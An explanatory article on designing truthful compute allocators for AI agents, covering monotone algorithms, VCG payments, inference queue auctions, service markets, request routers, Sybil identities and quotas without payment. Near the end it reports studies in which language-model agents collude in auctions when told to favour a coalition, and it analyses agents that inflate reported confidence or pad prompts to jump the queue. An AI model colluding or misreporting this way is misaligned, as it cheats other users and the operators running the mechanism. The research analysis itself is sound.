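Lecture slides from NTUA, the National Technical University of Athens, advise designers to check first whether a known approximation algorithm is already monotone, then to try adjusting one, or else to design a new one. For the running example, a small adjustment is enough. The developer deletes the table and its cap, keeps the fallback, and adds one comparison:

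- The *ranking plan* goes through the jobs in order of reported value per hour and admits each one that still fits.
- The *single-job plan* runs only the job with the highest report.
- The allocator uses the ranking plan unless the single-job plan is worth more. It breaks ties between jobs in a fixed order.

The new allocator is monotone because it meets Mu'alem and Nisan's condition for keeping the better of two plans. Ranking and picking the highest report are both monotone. If an agent raises its report and its job is still left out of a plan, that plan doesn't change, because a job that doesn't fit takes up no room. If the job is already in a plan, raising the report keeps the same jobs in the plan and raises the plan's value by the same amount.

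The new allocator also gets at least half of the best possible welfare, assuming that each job fits on its own. If all the jobs fit together, the ranking plan runs them all. Otherwise, the first job in the order that doesn't fit, together with the jobs ahead of it, would more than fill the cluster. No job outside this group is worth more per hour than any job in it, so no feasible plan can be worth more than the group. The jobs ahead are all in the ranking plan, and the job that didn't fit is worth no more than the single-job plan. The two plans together are therefore worth at least as much as the optimum, so the better one is worth at least half the optimum.

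When B reports $2, the ranking plan runs B unless A reports more than $20, but the single-job plan is worth more once A reports more than $2. A now wins whenever it reports more than $2, and it always pays $2. If its job is worth $25, it keeps $23 by reporting honestly, the same amount it used to get by reporting $9.

The old allocator was optimal whenever the reports added up to $12 or less, but the new one sometimes isn't. The new one guarantees at least half the optimal value, and in some cases it achieves barely more than that. If a cluster has 100 hours, one job needs 51 hours and is worth $52, and two others need 50 hours each and are worth $50 each, the allocator runs the $52 job even though the other two would together be worth $100. A developer who finds that loss unacceptable can use the scheme of Briest and colleagues, which takes more work to write.

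In the table, "full" means that honesty is best whatever the other agents do and however any random draws turn out, provided the original allocator makes no random choices of its own.

| Method | What the developer must know or supply | Truthfulness | Welfare lost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | agents can swap allocations | full | a factor of 1 + ε on top of the allocator's ratio |
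| Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov | which machines each job needs | full, through repeated bids | a factor that grows with the logarithm of the highest value, on top of the allocator's ratio |
| Dughmi and Roughgarden | a downward-closed problem and an allocator with an accuracy setting | in expectation | a share ε of the optimum |
| Lavi and Swamy | a linear program and an allocator proved to be within α of it | in expectation | a factor of α, in every case |
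| Briest and colleagues | an exact algorithm that is slow only when the numbers are large | full | a share ε of the optimum |
| Redesigned A and B allocator | job sizes and access to the code | full | at most half of the optimum |

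## How do allocators built for AI workloads secure truthfulness, and how well do they work?

The main model providers avoid the truthfulness problem by not asking customers what compute is worth to them. They sell faster service at fixed prices and set quotas based largely on each customer's history.

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list in November 2026, offers quite a long menu. For the model GPT-6.2 Astra, these are the prices of a million input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads:

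| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Batch | $4.00 |
| Background, done within 8 hours | $4.80 |
| Background, done within 2 hours | $5.60 |
| Standard | $8.00 |
| Fast | $16.00 |
| Ultrafast | $24.00, and $48.00 from March 2027 |

OpenAI's fast tier runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to its *Fast mode*. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a similar premium service. Anthropic also used to sell capacity commitments that put a customer's requests ahead of everyone else's, but its *Service tiers* now lists these as a legacy product, open only to customers who already have one. Google's *Priority inference* lists a surcharge of 75% to 100% for priority. Mistral's *Priority Tier* describes a queue that is served before standard traffic under heavy load and is open only to customers with an entitlement.

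Anthropic allocates capacity by quota, without bidding. Its *Rate limits* lists a limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5.2 for an organization on the lowest standard tier, and 4 million for one on the Scale tier. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and customers can ask for higher limits. A rule like this may give a firm some reason to use more than it needs now so that it qualifies for a larger quota later.

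A fixed price is truthful because an agent only decides whether to buy, and nothing it says changes the price. But the developer has to choose the price without knowing what the jobs are worth. The three jobs competing for ten GPUs have values of $200, $160 and $125 per GPU. At a price of $150 per GPU, the first two buy and welfare is $1,200, the same as under Roth's rule. At $170, only the first buys and welfare is $400. At $100, all three want to run but only two fit, and the developer has no reports to help it choose. If it serves them in random order, welfare averages $1,133.

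Providers also face the $100 case. When a customer's fast traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may move some of the customer's requests to standard speed and charge the standard rate. Google does the same with requests above a customer's priority limit. Neither rule identifies the requests for which delay would do the most harm.

### Auctioning places in the queue

*Inference Auctions* proposes letting users bid for earlier service at busy times. This is difficult because the order of requests affects how fast the server works. Before a language model answers, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a fast memory called the *KV cache*. If the next prompt opens with the same text, the server can reuse those results. The cache is small, so a server that alternates between two sets of long documents keeps discarding and recomputing the same results.

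SGLang, a program for serving language models, deals with this by arranging the waiting requests in a tree. Requests that start with the same text share a branch, and the server finishes one branch before starting the next, which is called *depth-first* order. As long as the cache can hold the longest request, no other order reuses more cached text.

The auction keeps the depth-first rule and uses bids only to choose which branch goes first at each fork. A bid is the stated value of moving a request from the back of the batch to the front. A request in between gets a fraction of that value equal to the fraction of the other requests that are behind it.

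Suppose four agents each have one request. Two ask about a contract and two about a manual.

| Agent | Document | Value of going first instead of last |
|---|---|---|
| D | contract | $12 |
| E | contract | $9 |
| F | manual | $15 |
| G | manual | $3 |

The contract branch has an average bid of $10.50 and the manual branch an average of $9, so the auction serves the contract first. The order is D, E, F, G. D gets its full $12, E gets two thirds of $9, F gets a third of $15 and G gets nothing, for a total welfare of $23. Serving the manual first would give $21. Sorting by bid alone would give $26, but the server would have to switch from the manual to the contract and back.

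Averages are the right comparison because moving a branch forward benefits all its requests, by an amount that depends on how many requests they overtake. If one branch has total bids F₁ and N₁ requests, and another has F₂ and N₂, putting the first ahead is better when F₁N₂ is greater than F₂N₁, which means the first has the higher average bid. The choice at one fork doesn't affect the value of the choice at another, so applying this rule at every fork gives the best depth-first order.

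The set of allowed orders depends on the prompts, not the bids, so the auction is maximal in range and VCG payments make it truthful. To set each agent's payment, the auction compares the actual order with the best order if that agent had bid zero.

| Agent | Order if it bid zero | Others' value in that order | Others' value in the actual order | Payment | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
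| D | F, G, E, D | $20 | $11 | $9 | $3 |
| E | F, G, D, E | $21 | $17 | $4 | $2 |
| F | D, E, G, F | $19 | $18 | $1 | $4 |
| G | D, E, F, G | $23 | $23 | $0 | $0 |

F has the highest value but goes third. It could get to the front by bidding more than $18, which would raise its branch's average above $10.50. It would then pay $13 for a place worth $15 to it and gain $2 instead of $4.

G's request has to stay in the tree when its bid goes to zero. If the auction removed the request, the other agents would have one fewer request behind them and their measured value would fall. Under the usual formula, the provider would then pay G for being in the queue.

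The depth-first rule never loses more than half of the best possible welfare. Reversing a depth-first order gives another depth-first order, and each request's shares in the two orders add up to 1. The two orders are therefore worth the sum of all the values between them, so at least one is worth half of that sum or more, and no order can be worth more than the whole sum. In the example, the values add up to $39, the order D, E, F, G is worth $23, and its reverse is worth $16.

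### A gap in the guarantee

The proof of truthfulness takes the prompts as given, but the agents write them. Suppose F adds a meaningless word to the start of its prompt. The prompt no longer shares an opening with G's, so F forms its own branch, with an average bid of $15, and goes first. F pays $8 for a place worth $15 and gains $7, compared with $4 before. F resembles the agent in Mu'alem and Nisan's example that wins by asking for a machine it doesn't need.

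The trick costs F money because the server can't reuse its work on the manual for F's request. OpenAI charges $8 per million new input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.40 per million cached ones, so F would pay about 3 cents more with a 4,000-token manual. That would deter F if it could gain only a cent, but not if it could gain $3.

### How much the auction gains

*Inference Auctions* reports tests on a single GPU running a 32-billion-parameter model with a queue of 1,024 requests. The prompts came from question-answering benchmarks, coding-agent logs, and reasoning tasks that branch into several lines of thought. The bids were mostly random draws, with a few very high values, and all were truthful. The experiments therefore measure welfare and speed but don't test whether users would bid honestly.

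When values were independent, the auction raised welfare by 12% to 18.6% over a depth-first order that ignores bids. The gain reached about 100% when only one group of requests, which shared an opening, bid above zero. In that case, serving the group first is best for both welfare and the cache. The cache worked as well as before, and the average wait for a first token barely changed.

The auction achieved about 80% of the welfare of sorting strictly by bid, well above the guaranteed half. But strict sorting was often very slow. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens in large shared branches, the average wait was 559 seconds under strict sorting and 46 seconds under the auction. Strict sorting also cut the share of prompt tokens that the server could reuse from 96% to 20%. For the coding agent's logs, it made the wait 2.4 times as long.

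The 80% figure probably understates the auction's performance, because the welfare measure counts only a request's rank in the queue. A user who moves from tenth to fifth place appears better off even if the whole queue has become twelve times slower.

The auction is much less useful in some conditions. With batches of 32 requests, it raised welfare by only 1%, because few requests shared a long opening. When all the prompts fitted in the cache, the depth-first rule saved no time and still achieved about 20% less welfare than strict sorting would have. Large batches also work poorly when demand is light. At one arrival per second, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 raised the average wait from 45 to 328 seconds, mostly because requests waited for their batch to fill. At four per second, the server was already overloaded, and the larger batches added only about 10 seconds.

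Computing the payments takes little time compared with serving the requests. For a batch of 1,024 requests that took minutes to serve, finding the order took less than a millisecond. A fast method then found all the payments in 34 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time it took to rerun the auction once per user.

### Bidding with a budget

An agent with a monthly budget may not want to bid its true value in every batch, since it could run out of money before its most important requests arrive. *Inference Auctions* therefore includes a *pacing* program that bids on a user's behalf, multiplying all the user's values by the same factor, 1/(1 + μ). The number μ starts at zero, rises after a batch in which the user spends more than its target, and falls after one in which it spends less, but never below zero. With the step size from the experiments, overspending by 40% in the first batch raises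 μ to 0.04 and lowers the next bids by about 4%.

If batches are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the program's total shortfall against the best bids in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of batches. The bound on the average shortfall per batch is therefore ten times smaller after 10,000 batches than after 100. Assuming an unchanging distribution is optimistic, because real demand changes over the day.

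Pacing makes users systematically under-report their values, which can put branches in the wrong order. If D and E both halve their bids, the contract's average falls to $5.25, the manual goes first, and welfare falls from $23 to $21. Welfare doesn't fall if everyone scales down by the same factor. If the scaling factors of competing branches never differ by more than a ratio κ, the auction keeps at least 1/κ of the best depth-first welfare. In simulations of 60 batches where half the users aimed to spend half of what truthful bidding would have cost them, welfare averaged 91% to 93% of the best depth-first welfare.

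Collusion remains an open problem. VCG payments protect against a single user who lies, but not against several who coordinate their bids.

### When services depend on each other

An inference auction orders requests on one server. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that buy services running on several owners' machines. One of their examples is a traffic alert that needs a city's camera feeds and a cloud provider's model. Each machine has limited capacity and supports some of the services on sale.

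The result depends on how these sets of services overlap. They are *nested* if, for any two machines, their sets either share no services or one contains the other. If the sets are nested, the allocator can consider tasks from the highest value to the lowest and admit each one that fits. By a theorem of Edmonds, this greedy method finds an optimal allocation when every task needs one unit of one service.

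A *crossing* breaks this. Suppose one machine supports services 1 and 2, another supports services 2 and 3, and each has room for one task. Each service has one task, and the three are worth $8, $10 and $8. The greedy method admits the $10 task, which fills both machines, although the other two tasks together are worth $16. Under VCG payments the winner would pay $16, so its owner would lose $6 by being honest and could avoid the loss by reporting less than $8.

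Lovén and colleagues tested this on three small networks, each with eight nodes and the same capacities. The first was a tree, the second was a fan in which every internal node supported every service, and the third was the tree with one extra link that created a crossing. At high load, demand was 35% above capacity. Over 2,000 rounds on each network, the greedy method always found the optimum on the tree and the fan. On the network with the crossing, it missed the optimum in 14.7% of rounds but reached at least 95.3% of the optimum in every round.

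The effect on incentives was larger. The test covered 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity. One agent at a time tried false reports, usually between 7 and 24, while the others stayed honest. On the tree and the fan, no agent gained more than rounding error by lying. With the crossing, an agent could profit by lying in 13 of the 20 combinations, the same 13 where the greedy method sometimes missed the optimum. With 90 agents and full capacity, an agent gained 0.151 from the best lie on average over ten runs, and 0.364 in the most extreme run. For comparison, an admitted task in the main experiment produced about 0.64 of welfare on average.

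Lovén and colleagues conclude that truthfulness depends on exactness, which is right for VCG payments, but the crossing doesn't rule out truthfulness under other prices. The greedy method ranks tasks and admits them in order, and Lehmann and colleagues proved that this procedure is monotone. If each agent has one task and the task's value is the only private information, threshold prices make the method truthful even with a crossing. In the small example, the winner would pay $8 for its $10 task. But agents in the experiment averaged about 1.5 tasks per round, and an agent with two tasks might misreport one to help the other.

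Another option is to compute the exact optimum, which makes VCG payments truthful on any network. Nesting only makes the optimum quick to find. An exact search is practical on eight nodes, but the problem is NP-hard on large networks with arbitrary dependencies.

### What it costs to remove the crossing

As a remedy, Lovén and colleagues propose an *integrator*, a broker that controls a group of machines and sells their combined output as one simple product. It advertises less capacity than the machines have, so that it can deliver any combination of orders it accepts. The agents then see a nested network.

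The integrator removed the greedy method's errors, but it also cut admitted tasks from about 92 to about 74 per round. Median delay fell by 17%, but only because the system was doing less work. In the version without price smoothing, welfare fell by about 3 percentage points relative to a congestion-aware benchmark. The greedy method's errors lost less than 1% of the optimum on average, so the integrator makes sense only if the developer cares mainly about honest reports.

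Policy can also create crossings. When Lovén and colleagues imposed a joint usage limit on two services in different domains, it created a crossing in the tree, and the greedy method missed the optimum in 14.4% of rounds. Splitting the limit between the domains made the method exact again but lost about 10 tasks per round. A shared tool can have the same effect. When the team combined two recorded workflows of language-model agents that used a common tool, the greedy method missed the optimum in 2.6% of rounds.

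### Posted prices against a market

Lovén and colleagues also ran a market that adjusts its prices until demand roughly matches capacity. They compared it with fixed prices and with a posted price that changed each round in response to demand, across six combinations of network and interface. Under fixed prices, the system admitted buyers in random order or by deadline, and buyers did not have to report what their tasks were worth.

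At medium load, the market produced more welfare than the posted prices in all six cases. At high load, it did about as well as fixed prices and random admission, with better results in two cases, worse in two and equal in two. The responsive price beat the market in four of the six, by up to 3.9 percentage points of the benchmark. The ranking partly depends on how the simulation models congestion. When delays rose more steeply with load, the fixed prices beat the market in three of the high-load cases and lost in one.

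These results assume honest reports, but the market doesn't ensure them. It searches for prices for only 15 steps and then rations any remaining shortage by reported value minus price, so agents that report higher values get priority. On the tree, agents could gain by lying at 12 of the 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity, most often by exaggerating their values by 10% to 30%. The share of runs with a profitable lie rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% at a tenth of capacity.

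A developer with scarce compute would therefore have little reason to prefer this market to a responsive posted price, which achieves similar welfare without depending on honest reports. However, an agent's purchases today can affect tomorrow's posted price, although a small buyer among many has little influence.

### Matching requests to models

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that assigns clients' requests to language-model agents run by different owners. The router predicts the quality, delay and cost of each pairing, including the savings if an agent's cache already holds the earlier part of a conversation. It then chooses the set of pairings with the highest total value minus cost and charges clients VCG payments.

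Unlike many routing problems, this one can be solved exactly because it is a matching problem. Each request needs one agent, each agent can take a limited number of requests, and the value of a pairing doesn't depend on the other pairings. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the optimum quickly. The router collects requests for up to about 10 milliseconds and solves the problem for the whole batch, then solves it again with each request removed in turn to calculate the payments.

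Two guarantees in *IEMAS* depend on this exactness. The first is that clients do best by reporting their true values, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate algorithm would undermine it. The second is that clients' payments always cover the agents' costs. If one client leaves, the others can keep their current pairings, so their exact optimum is at least as good as what they have now. A heuristic might find a worse allocation when it recalculates without that client, whose payment could then fall below the cost of serving it.

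The theorem covers only the clients, although the abstract promises "truthful capability reporting". It assumes that agents report their costs honestly, on the grounds that the router can measure token use. It also relies on the router's predictions, so a client that knows a prediction is wrong might do better by misreporting its value to correct for the error.

For large networks, Liu and colleagues divide the agents into hubs and send each request to a hub based on the request's subject and quality requirements. The matching is exact only within a hub, so the proof of truthfulness does not rule out a client gaining by misdescribing its task to reach a different hub.

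The router's performance was good but uneven. On a benchmark of conversations, it let agents reuse 80% of the prompt text, compared with 53% for the best rival router. Liu and colleagues report a cost saving of about 35% over a router that was not the cheapest rival, and the saving over the cheapest was 27%. The headline speed-up of 2.9 times matches the gap to the slowest router on a different benchmark, where random assignment was only 17% slower than *IEMAS*. In a test of incentives over 100 rounds, honest bidding earned more than bidding too high, too low or at random, but testing three simple ways of lying gives only weak evidence that honesty is better than every other way.

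### Why none of these is a wrapper

None of the three auction designs makes an existing heuristic truthful. The inference auction's software runs in front of an unmodified SGLang server, but it sets the server to process requests in the order they arrive. This disables SGLang's own ordering rule, which the auction replaces with one that can be solved exactly. Lovén and colleagues simplify the network until a greedy method is exact, and Liu and colleagues start from a problem that already has a fast exact solution.

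In each case, the designers relied on a particular feature of the workload, such as shared prompts or nested dependencies. A developer whose scheduler handles many unrelated constraints may not find a similar restriction that is easy to solve and loses little welfare.

A posted price can secure truthfulness without changing the scheduler's code. The developer announces a price, asks each agent only whether it wants to buy, and runs the allocator on the buyers as if all their jobs had the same value. An agent pays only if its job runs. If the job is worth more than the price, asking to buy can never hurt the agent, however erratically the allocator behaves. This works even for the allocator with the capped table, because the allocator never receives the agents' values. With a price of $5, agent A buys the cluster whether its job is worth $9 or $15. But if A's job is worth $4 and B's is worth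 $2, nobody buys and the cluster sits idle.

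## Do AI agents and API quotas fit the theory's assumptions?

Myerson's theorem assumes that each agent has one private number, pays in money, knows what it wants, acts alone and plays once. AI agents that share compute can violate all of these assumptions, and some violations matter far more than others.

### Private job sizes and deadlines

Suppose a ten-GPU cluster gives priority to large jobs because they are hard to fit in later. It first admits jobs with a reported size of five GPUs or more, then the smaller ones. It ranks each group by value per GPU and skips any job that doesn't fit. Job A needs 2 GPUs and is worth $400, B needs 5 and is worth $800, and C needs 4 and is worth $300. If all reports are truthful, B and A run and C doesn't fit. Raising a job's reported value can only move it up within its group, so the allocator is monotone, and threshold prices remove any reason to misstate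 a value.

But C can claim to need five GPUs. It then joins B in the first group, and the two fill the cluster, leaving no room for A. C's threshold price is zero, because a job of that size would run no matter what value C reported. C gains $300, and welfare falls from $1,200 to $1,100.

The remedy is to extend the monotonicity test to everything an agent can misstate. A job that wins must still win if it claims fewer GPUs or a shorter running time. Its threshold price then never falls when it claims more, so its owner gains nothing by exaggerating its needs. In Dehghan and colleagues' model, claiming too little doesn't help either, because the job fails to finish and its owner still has to pay. Threshold prices then make it best to report value, size and duration all truthfully. Ranking all jobs by value per GPU passes the extended test, since a smaller claim moves a job up the list and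 takes less room. Jobs that save their progress are harder to handle, because a run that ends too early still has some value if the owner can book the rest later.

Deadlines raise a similar problem. A scheduler that favours urgent jobs rewards agents for claiming earlier deadlines than they have, so claiming a later deadline must never make a job lose. An agent might then claim a deadline later than its real one and hope that its job finishes in time anyway. The developer can prevent this by withholding the results until the claimed deadline.

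Agents may also misstate how well they will use the compute. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents that compete to be selected based on the confidence they report. The Brier score, a standard way to reward accurate probabilities, penalizes an agent by the square of its error. An agent that is 60% sure of success loses 0.0121 points on average by claiming 71%. If that claim gets it selected over a rival that reports 70%, and selection is worth more than 0.0121 points, the agent gains by exaggerating.

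### Clients with several private values

The extended test works because each agent still wants one specific thing. If a client has a separate value for each type of machine, the allocator must meet a stronger condition, *cycle monotonicity*. This requires that if any list of possible clients is arranged in a circle and each gets the allocation meant for the next, their total value never rises. Archer and Kleinberg, in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, credit Rochet with proving in 1987 that prices can make an allocator truthful exactly when it satisfies this condition.

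Suppose there are three possible kinds of client, and the allocator gives bundle 1 to the first, bundle 2 to the second and bundle 3 to the third.

| Kind of client | Value of bundle 1 | Value of bundle 2 | Value of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | $10 | $12 | $6 |
| second | $6 | $10 | $12 |
| third | $12 | $6 | $10 |

If any two kinds swapped bundles, their total value would fall from $20 to $18, so every pair passes the pairwise test. But if each kind took the next one's bundle, the total for all three would rise from $30 to $36. To keep the first kind honest, bundle 2 must cost at least $2 more than bundle 1. By the same reasoning, bundle 3 must cost at least $2 more than bundle 2, and bundle 1 at least $2 more than bundle 3, so no prices can keep all three kinds honest.

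When a client has one private number, checking pairs is enough, and the condition reduces to ordinary monotonicity. Checking pairs is also enough for richer preferences if there are finitely many possible allocations and the set of possible values is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible lists of values is also possible. It is not enough when the allocator can hand out any fraction of a cluster, even if the client has only two private numbers. In 2008, Archer and Kleinberg knew of only one mechanism, by Lavi and Swamy, whose designers had enforced cycle monotonicity directly.

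Archer and Kleinberg's theorem makes truthfulness easier to check. If the possible values form a convex set, an allocator that is truthful in a small neighbourhood of every report is truthful everywhere. For a program with branches, this roughly means checking each branch and then the boundaries between them. The allocator with the capped table fails at the boundary where A's report passes $10 and the program switches methods. But a wrapper has no access to the branches, and no general wrapper works for a buyer with many item values anyway.

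### One principal, many agents

A principal with a single job can also register several agents. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) distinguishes principals from the identities they use in a mechanism, and calls an identity a *Sybil* if its principal already controls another one.

Suppose one principal has a job that needs all ten GPUs and is worth $900. A second principal's job also needs all ten but is worth only $500, so it loses. The second principal then registers two agents, each claiming to have a five-GPU job worth $900. Their claims total $1,800, so they win the cluster. Neither agent pays anything under VCG, because removing just one of them would leave the other bidders with at most $900 in reported value, the same as they get now. The second principal therefore runs its $500 job for free in place of the $900 job.

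The developer can prevent this by charging principals instead of agents. When *Inference Auctions* calculates a user's payment, it sets all of that user's bids to zero, and Lovén and colleagues remove an agent together with all its tasks. Under this rule, the second principal would pay $900 for a job worth $500. But the rule works only if the developer knows which agents belong to the same principal.

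Ownership of the agents matters even when nobody pays. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) proves that an allocator that ignores ownership cannot guarantee each principal a proportional share. If a developer divides a quota equally among 20 agents registered by ten principals, a principal that registered 11 of them gets 55% of the quota instead of 10%.

*Identity Amortization* (2026) shows that making each registration costly fails as a defence when a principal can pay for one resource and use it to back many identities. Some auctions avoid the problem by design. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) proves that, in a family of auctions for bidders with budgets, bidding honestly under one identity is at least as good as splitting into several that all trade in the same direction.

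### Quotas without payment

Companies often give their own teams quota for free, so they can't charge the payments that Myerson's formula requires. In a truthful mechanism, when an agent raises its reported value from s to t, its payment must rise by at least s times the extra quota it receives. If every payment is zero, the extra quota must be zero too, so the only truthful allocators are those that ignore what an agent reports about its own value.

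Honest reports of how much compute an agent can use are easier to get. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes LendRecoup, a rule for sharing resources that caps each agent's share at its reported demand. Raising the cap doesn't change a share that is already below it, and an honest agent whose share reaches the cap has all the compute it can use. No false report helps an agent in the current round, though this argument doesn't cover later rounds.

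Another option is an internal currency. In the Google market that Sivan and colleagues describe, central administrators set each business unit's total purchasing power, and the unit divides its credits among its teams. Credits can replace money only if a team that saves them can later buy something it values. A team will spend all its credits if they would otherwise expire worthless. But when credits carry over, the team has to weigh its current bid against its future needs, which a formula for a single round doesn't cover.

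Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, use future priority in place of money. In their model, n agents share one server for T periods. Each agent receives a new job every period, and its value is private. The server can run one job per period, and each waiting job expires with a fixed probability. A job counts as high-valued if it is in the top 1/n of its owner's own range. With ten agents, that is the top tenth. In each period, the mechanism works as follows:

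1. Each agent reports how many high-valued jobs it has waiting.
2. The mechanism estimates how the report changes the number of high-valued jobs that each other agent can expect to run, compared with a typical report. It records any harm as a debt and any benefit as a repayment.
3. An agent whose debt to any other agent exceeds a limit must report zero until the debt falls back.
4. The server goes to a randomly chosen agent among those that reported at least one job.

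Suppose two agents have jobs that cannot wait, so each has a high-valued job half the time. Before the first agent reports, the second can expect to run 3/8 of a high-valued job in the period. This falls to 1/4 if the first agent reports a job and rises to 1/2 if it doesn't. The first agent's debt therefore grows by 1/8 when it reports a job and shrinks by 1/8 when it doesn't. An honest agent's debt goes up and down around zero. An agent that always reports a job builds up debt until it reaches the limit, and can then report one only every other period.

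When jobs can wait, a report affects many later periods. Lin and colleagues estimate this effect by simulating the future twice with the same random events, once from the actual report and once from a typical one. They stop when the two simulations coincide, which on average takes time proportional to n² per period.

The benchmark is an agent's *ideal utility*, the value it would get if the server ran the best 1/n of all its jobs. With n agents and T periods, an honest agent is guaranteed a certain fraction of this on average, minus an error that grows roughly like √(nT), even if all the other agents collude against it. The fraction is at least 63% and approaches 100% over long horizons as jobs become less likely to expire. No scheduler could guarantee every agent a larger fraction, even with full information. With ten agents and a million periods, the error is about 3% of the ideal if jobs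 are either high-valued or worthless, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the market clears once a minute, a million periods take almost two years, and the error after one week would be about 32%.

This guarantee is weaker than truthfulness, because an agent may do better by not following the prescribed strategy. Suppose an agent has something valuable to run only half as often as the mechanism is designed for. If it reports only those jobs, the other agents clear their queues faster, and the server is free more often when the agent needs it. The model also assumes that every job takes one period on a single server, and that values are independent across agents and periods. The developer doesn't need to know how values are distributed, but it must replace its allocator. An earlier technique by Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer can carry over the welfare guarantee of any mechanism with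 payments to one without them, with an error that becomes negligible over many rounds, but it requires the developer to know the distributions.

### Values that depend on the prompt

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that VCG payments fail for language-model agents because the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. Suppose an agent and a rival each get one of two nodes. Under its actual prompt, the agent values the fast node at $10 and the slow one at $6. Under another prompt, it would value the fast node at $6 and the slow one at $15. The rival values the fast node at $3 and the slow one at $9. The agent gets the fast node if it reports honestly, but the slow one if it reports the values from the other prompt. Guo concludes in the proof that an agent can gain from this kind of lie.

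The proof reaches this conclusion only because it reverses the sign of the VCG charge. It charges an agent the others' welfare with the agent present minus their welfare without it, so an agent gets paid for harming its rivals. In the example, the honest agent pays nothing and gains $10. Lying costs the rival $6, so under the reversed rule the lying agent receives $6 plus a node worth $6, a gain of $12. With the correct sign, the lying agent pays $6 for that node and gains nothing. VCG payments make honesty best for whatever values the agent has when it reports, regardless of how the prompt produced them.

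A prompt's wording can still cause mistakes, because the value that matters is the principal's. If a job is worth $500 to the principal but the prompt leads the agent to report $300, the job loses at a threshold price of $400 and the principal forgoes a gain of $100. Under a truthful mechanism, the principal does best by instructing the agent to report $500, so it has a reason to correct the prompt. The developer can't detect the error, and the allocation suffers until the principal notices it.

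Guo's measurements suggest that such reversals are fairly rare. In 500 test games with older models such as GPT-4, they accounted for 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points of the estimated rate of deviation from honest play, while other reasoning errors accounted for 11 to 19 points.

### Repeated rounds

An agent with a budget may bid below its true value, which is why *Inference Auctions* includes a pacing program. Even without a budget, an agent may misreport now to get better terms later.

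Auctions that are each truthful on their own can reward misreporting when one day's bids affect the next day's price. Suppose an agent values a block of GPU time at $100 every day, and its only rival always bids $20. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, but the developer sets a minimum price for the second day at 80% of the first day's higher bid. If the agent bids $100 on both days, it pays $20 and then $80, so its total value minus payments is $100. If it bids $30 on the first day and $100 on the second, it still wins both days but pays $20 and then $24, which raises its gain to $156.

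*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* includes an auction that takes each agent's report, subtracts the cost of the resources the agent would use, and picks the highest result. The proof that this auction is truthful covers *myopic* agents, which care only about the current round. A developer can reduce agents' incentive to look ahead by updating the auction's learned prices less often, but this also makes the prices less accurate.

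Repetition also helps agents learn how the allocator behaves. A market that clears every minute lets an agent try 1,440 slightly different reports a day and see what each one gets. That is enough to find many dips that a developer's tests would miss. Under a fully truthful mechanism, an agent can't gain by misreporting in any single round, but under a Bayesian truthful one, it may profit from what it learns about its rivals.

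### Collusion and a dishonest operator

Truthfulness means only that no agent gains by lying alone, so agents can still gain by colluding. Under Roth's ranking rule with the original three jobs, C's losing report of $500 sets the prices that A and B pay, which are $250 and $625. If C agrees to report nothing, A and B run for free and can share the $875 they save with C.

Language-model agents can make such deals. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) had models trade as buyers and sellers, and found that sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers running on the same model. In *Colosseum* (2026), agents told to favour a coalition showed clearer signs of collusion in their messages than agents given no such instruction. A principal may therefore be able to get its agents to collude just by telling them to.

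The developer may cheat as well. B can't see C's report, so a developer that falsely says C reported $630 can charge B $787.50 instead of $625. Randomized payments are even harder to check. The single-run method of Babaioff and colleagues pays honest agents through rare, large rebates, and a dishonest developer could make sure that none is ever drawn. If the method lowers an agent's report in 1% of rounds, an honest developer would still have a 37% chance of going 100 rounds without lowering it.

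Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that their VCG design doesn't protect against groups of agents acting together, gives no guarantee across rounds and doesn't ensure that the operator is honest. Publishing all the reports after each round would let agents recompute their prices, but it would also reveal their values to rivals. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that the developer ran the published program without revealing the inputs. Guo puts the overhead at 110 to 190 times for each nonlinear step of a neural network, but it might be acceptable for an allocator that only sorts a few dozen jobs. A fixed posted price avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't depend on anyone's report and every agent can see it in advance.

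### Do language-model agents report honestly?

A truthful mechanism makes honesty the best strategy, but an agent may not recognize this. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested models in a three-bidder auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Values ranged from $0 to $49. Four older or smaller models bid too little on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). People in similar experiments tend to bid too much.

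These errors look more like habit than strategy. GPT-4o bid 88% of its value on average in this auction, where shading a bid can only hurt, and 82% in one where winners pay their own bids and shading makes sense. Gemma's average shortfall dropped sharply, to $0.30, when the price rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay in. A short statement that a bid decides whether the agent wins, and not what it pays, reduced the average error across the four models from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about what their rivals would do increased it from $3.16 to $3.93.

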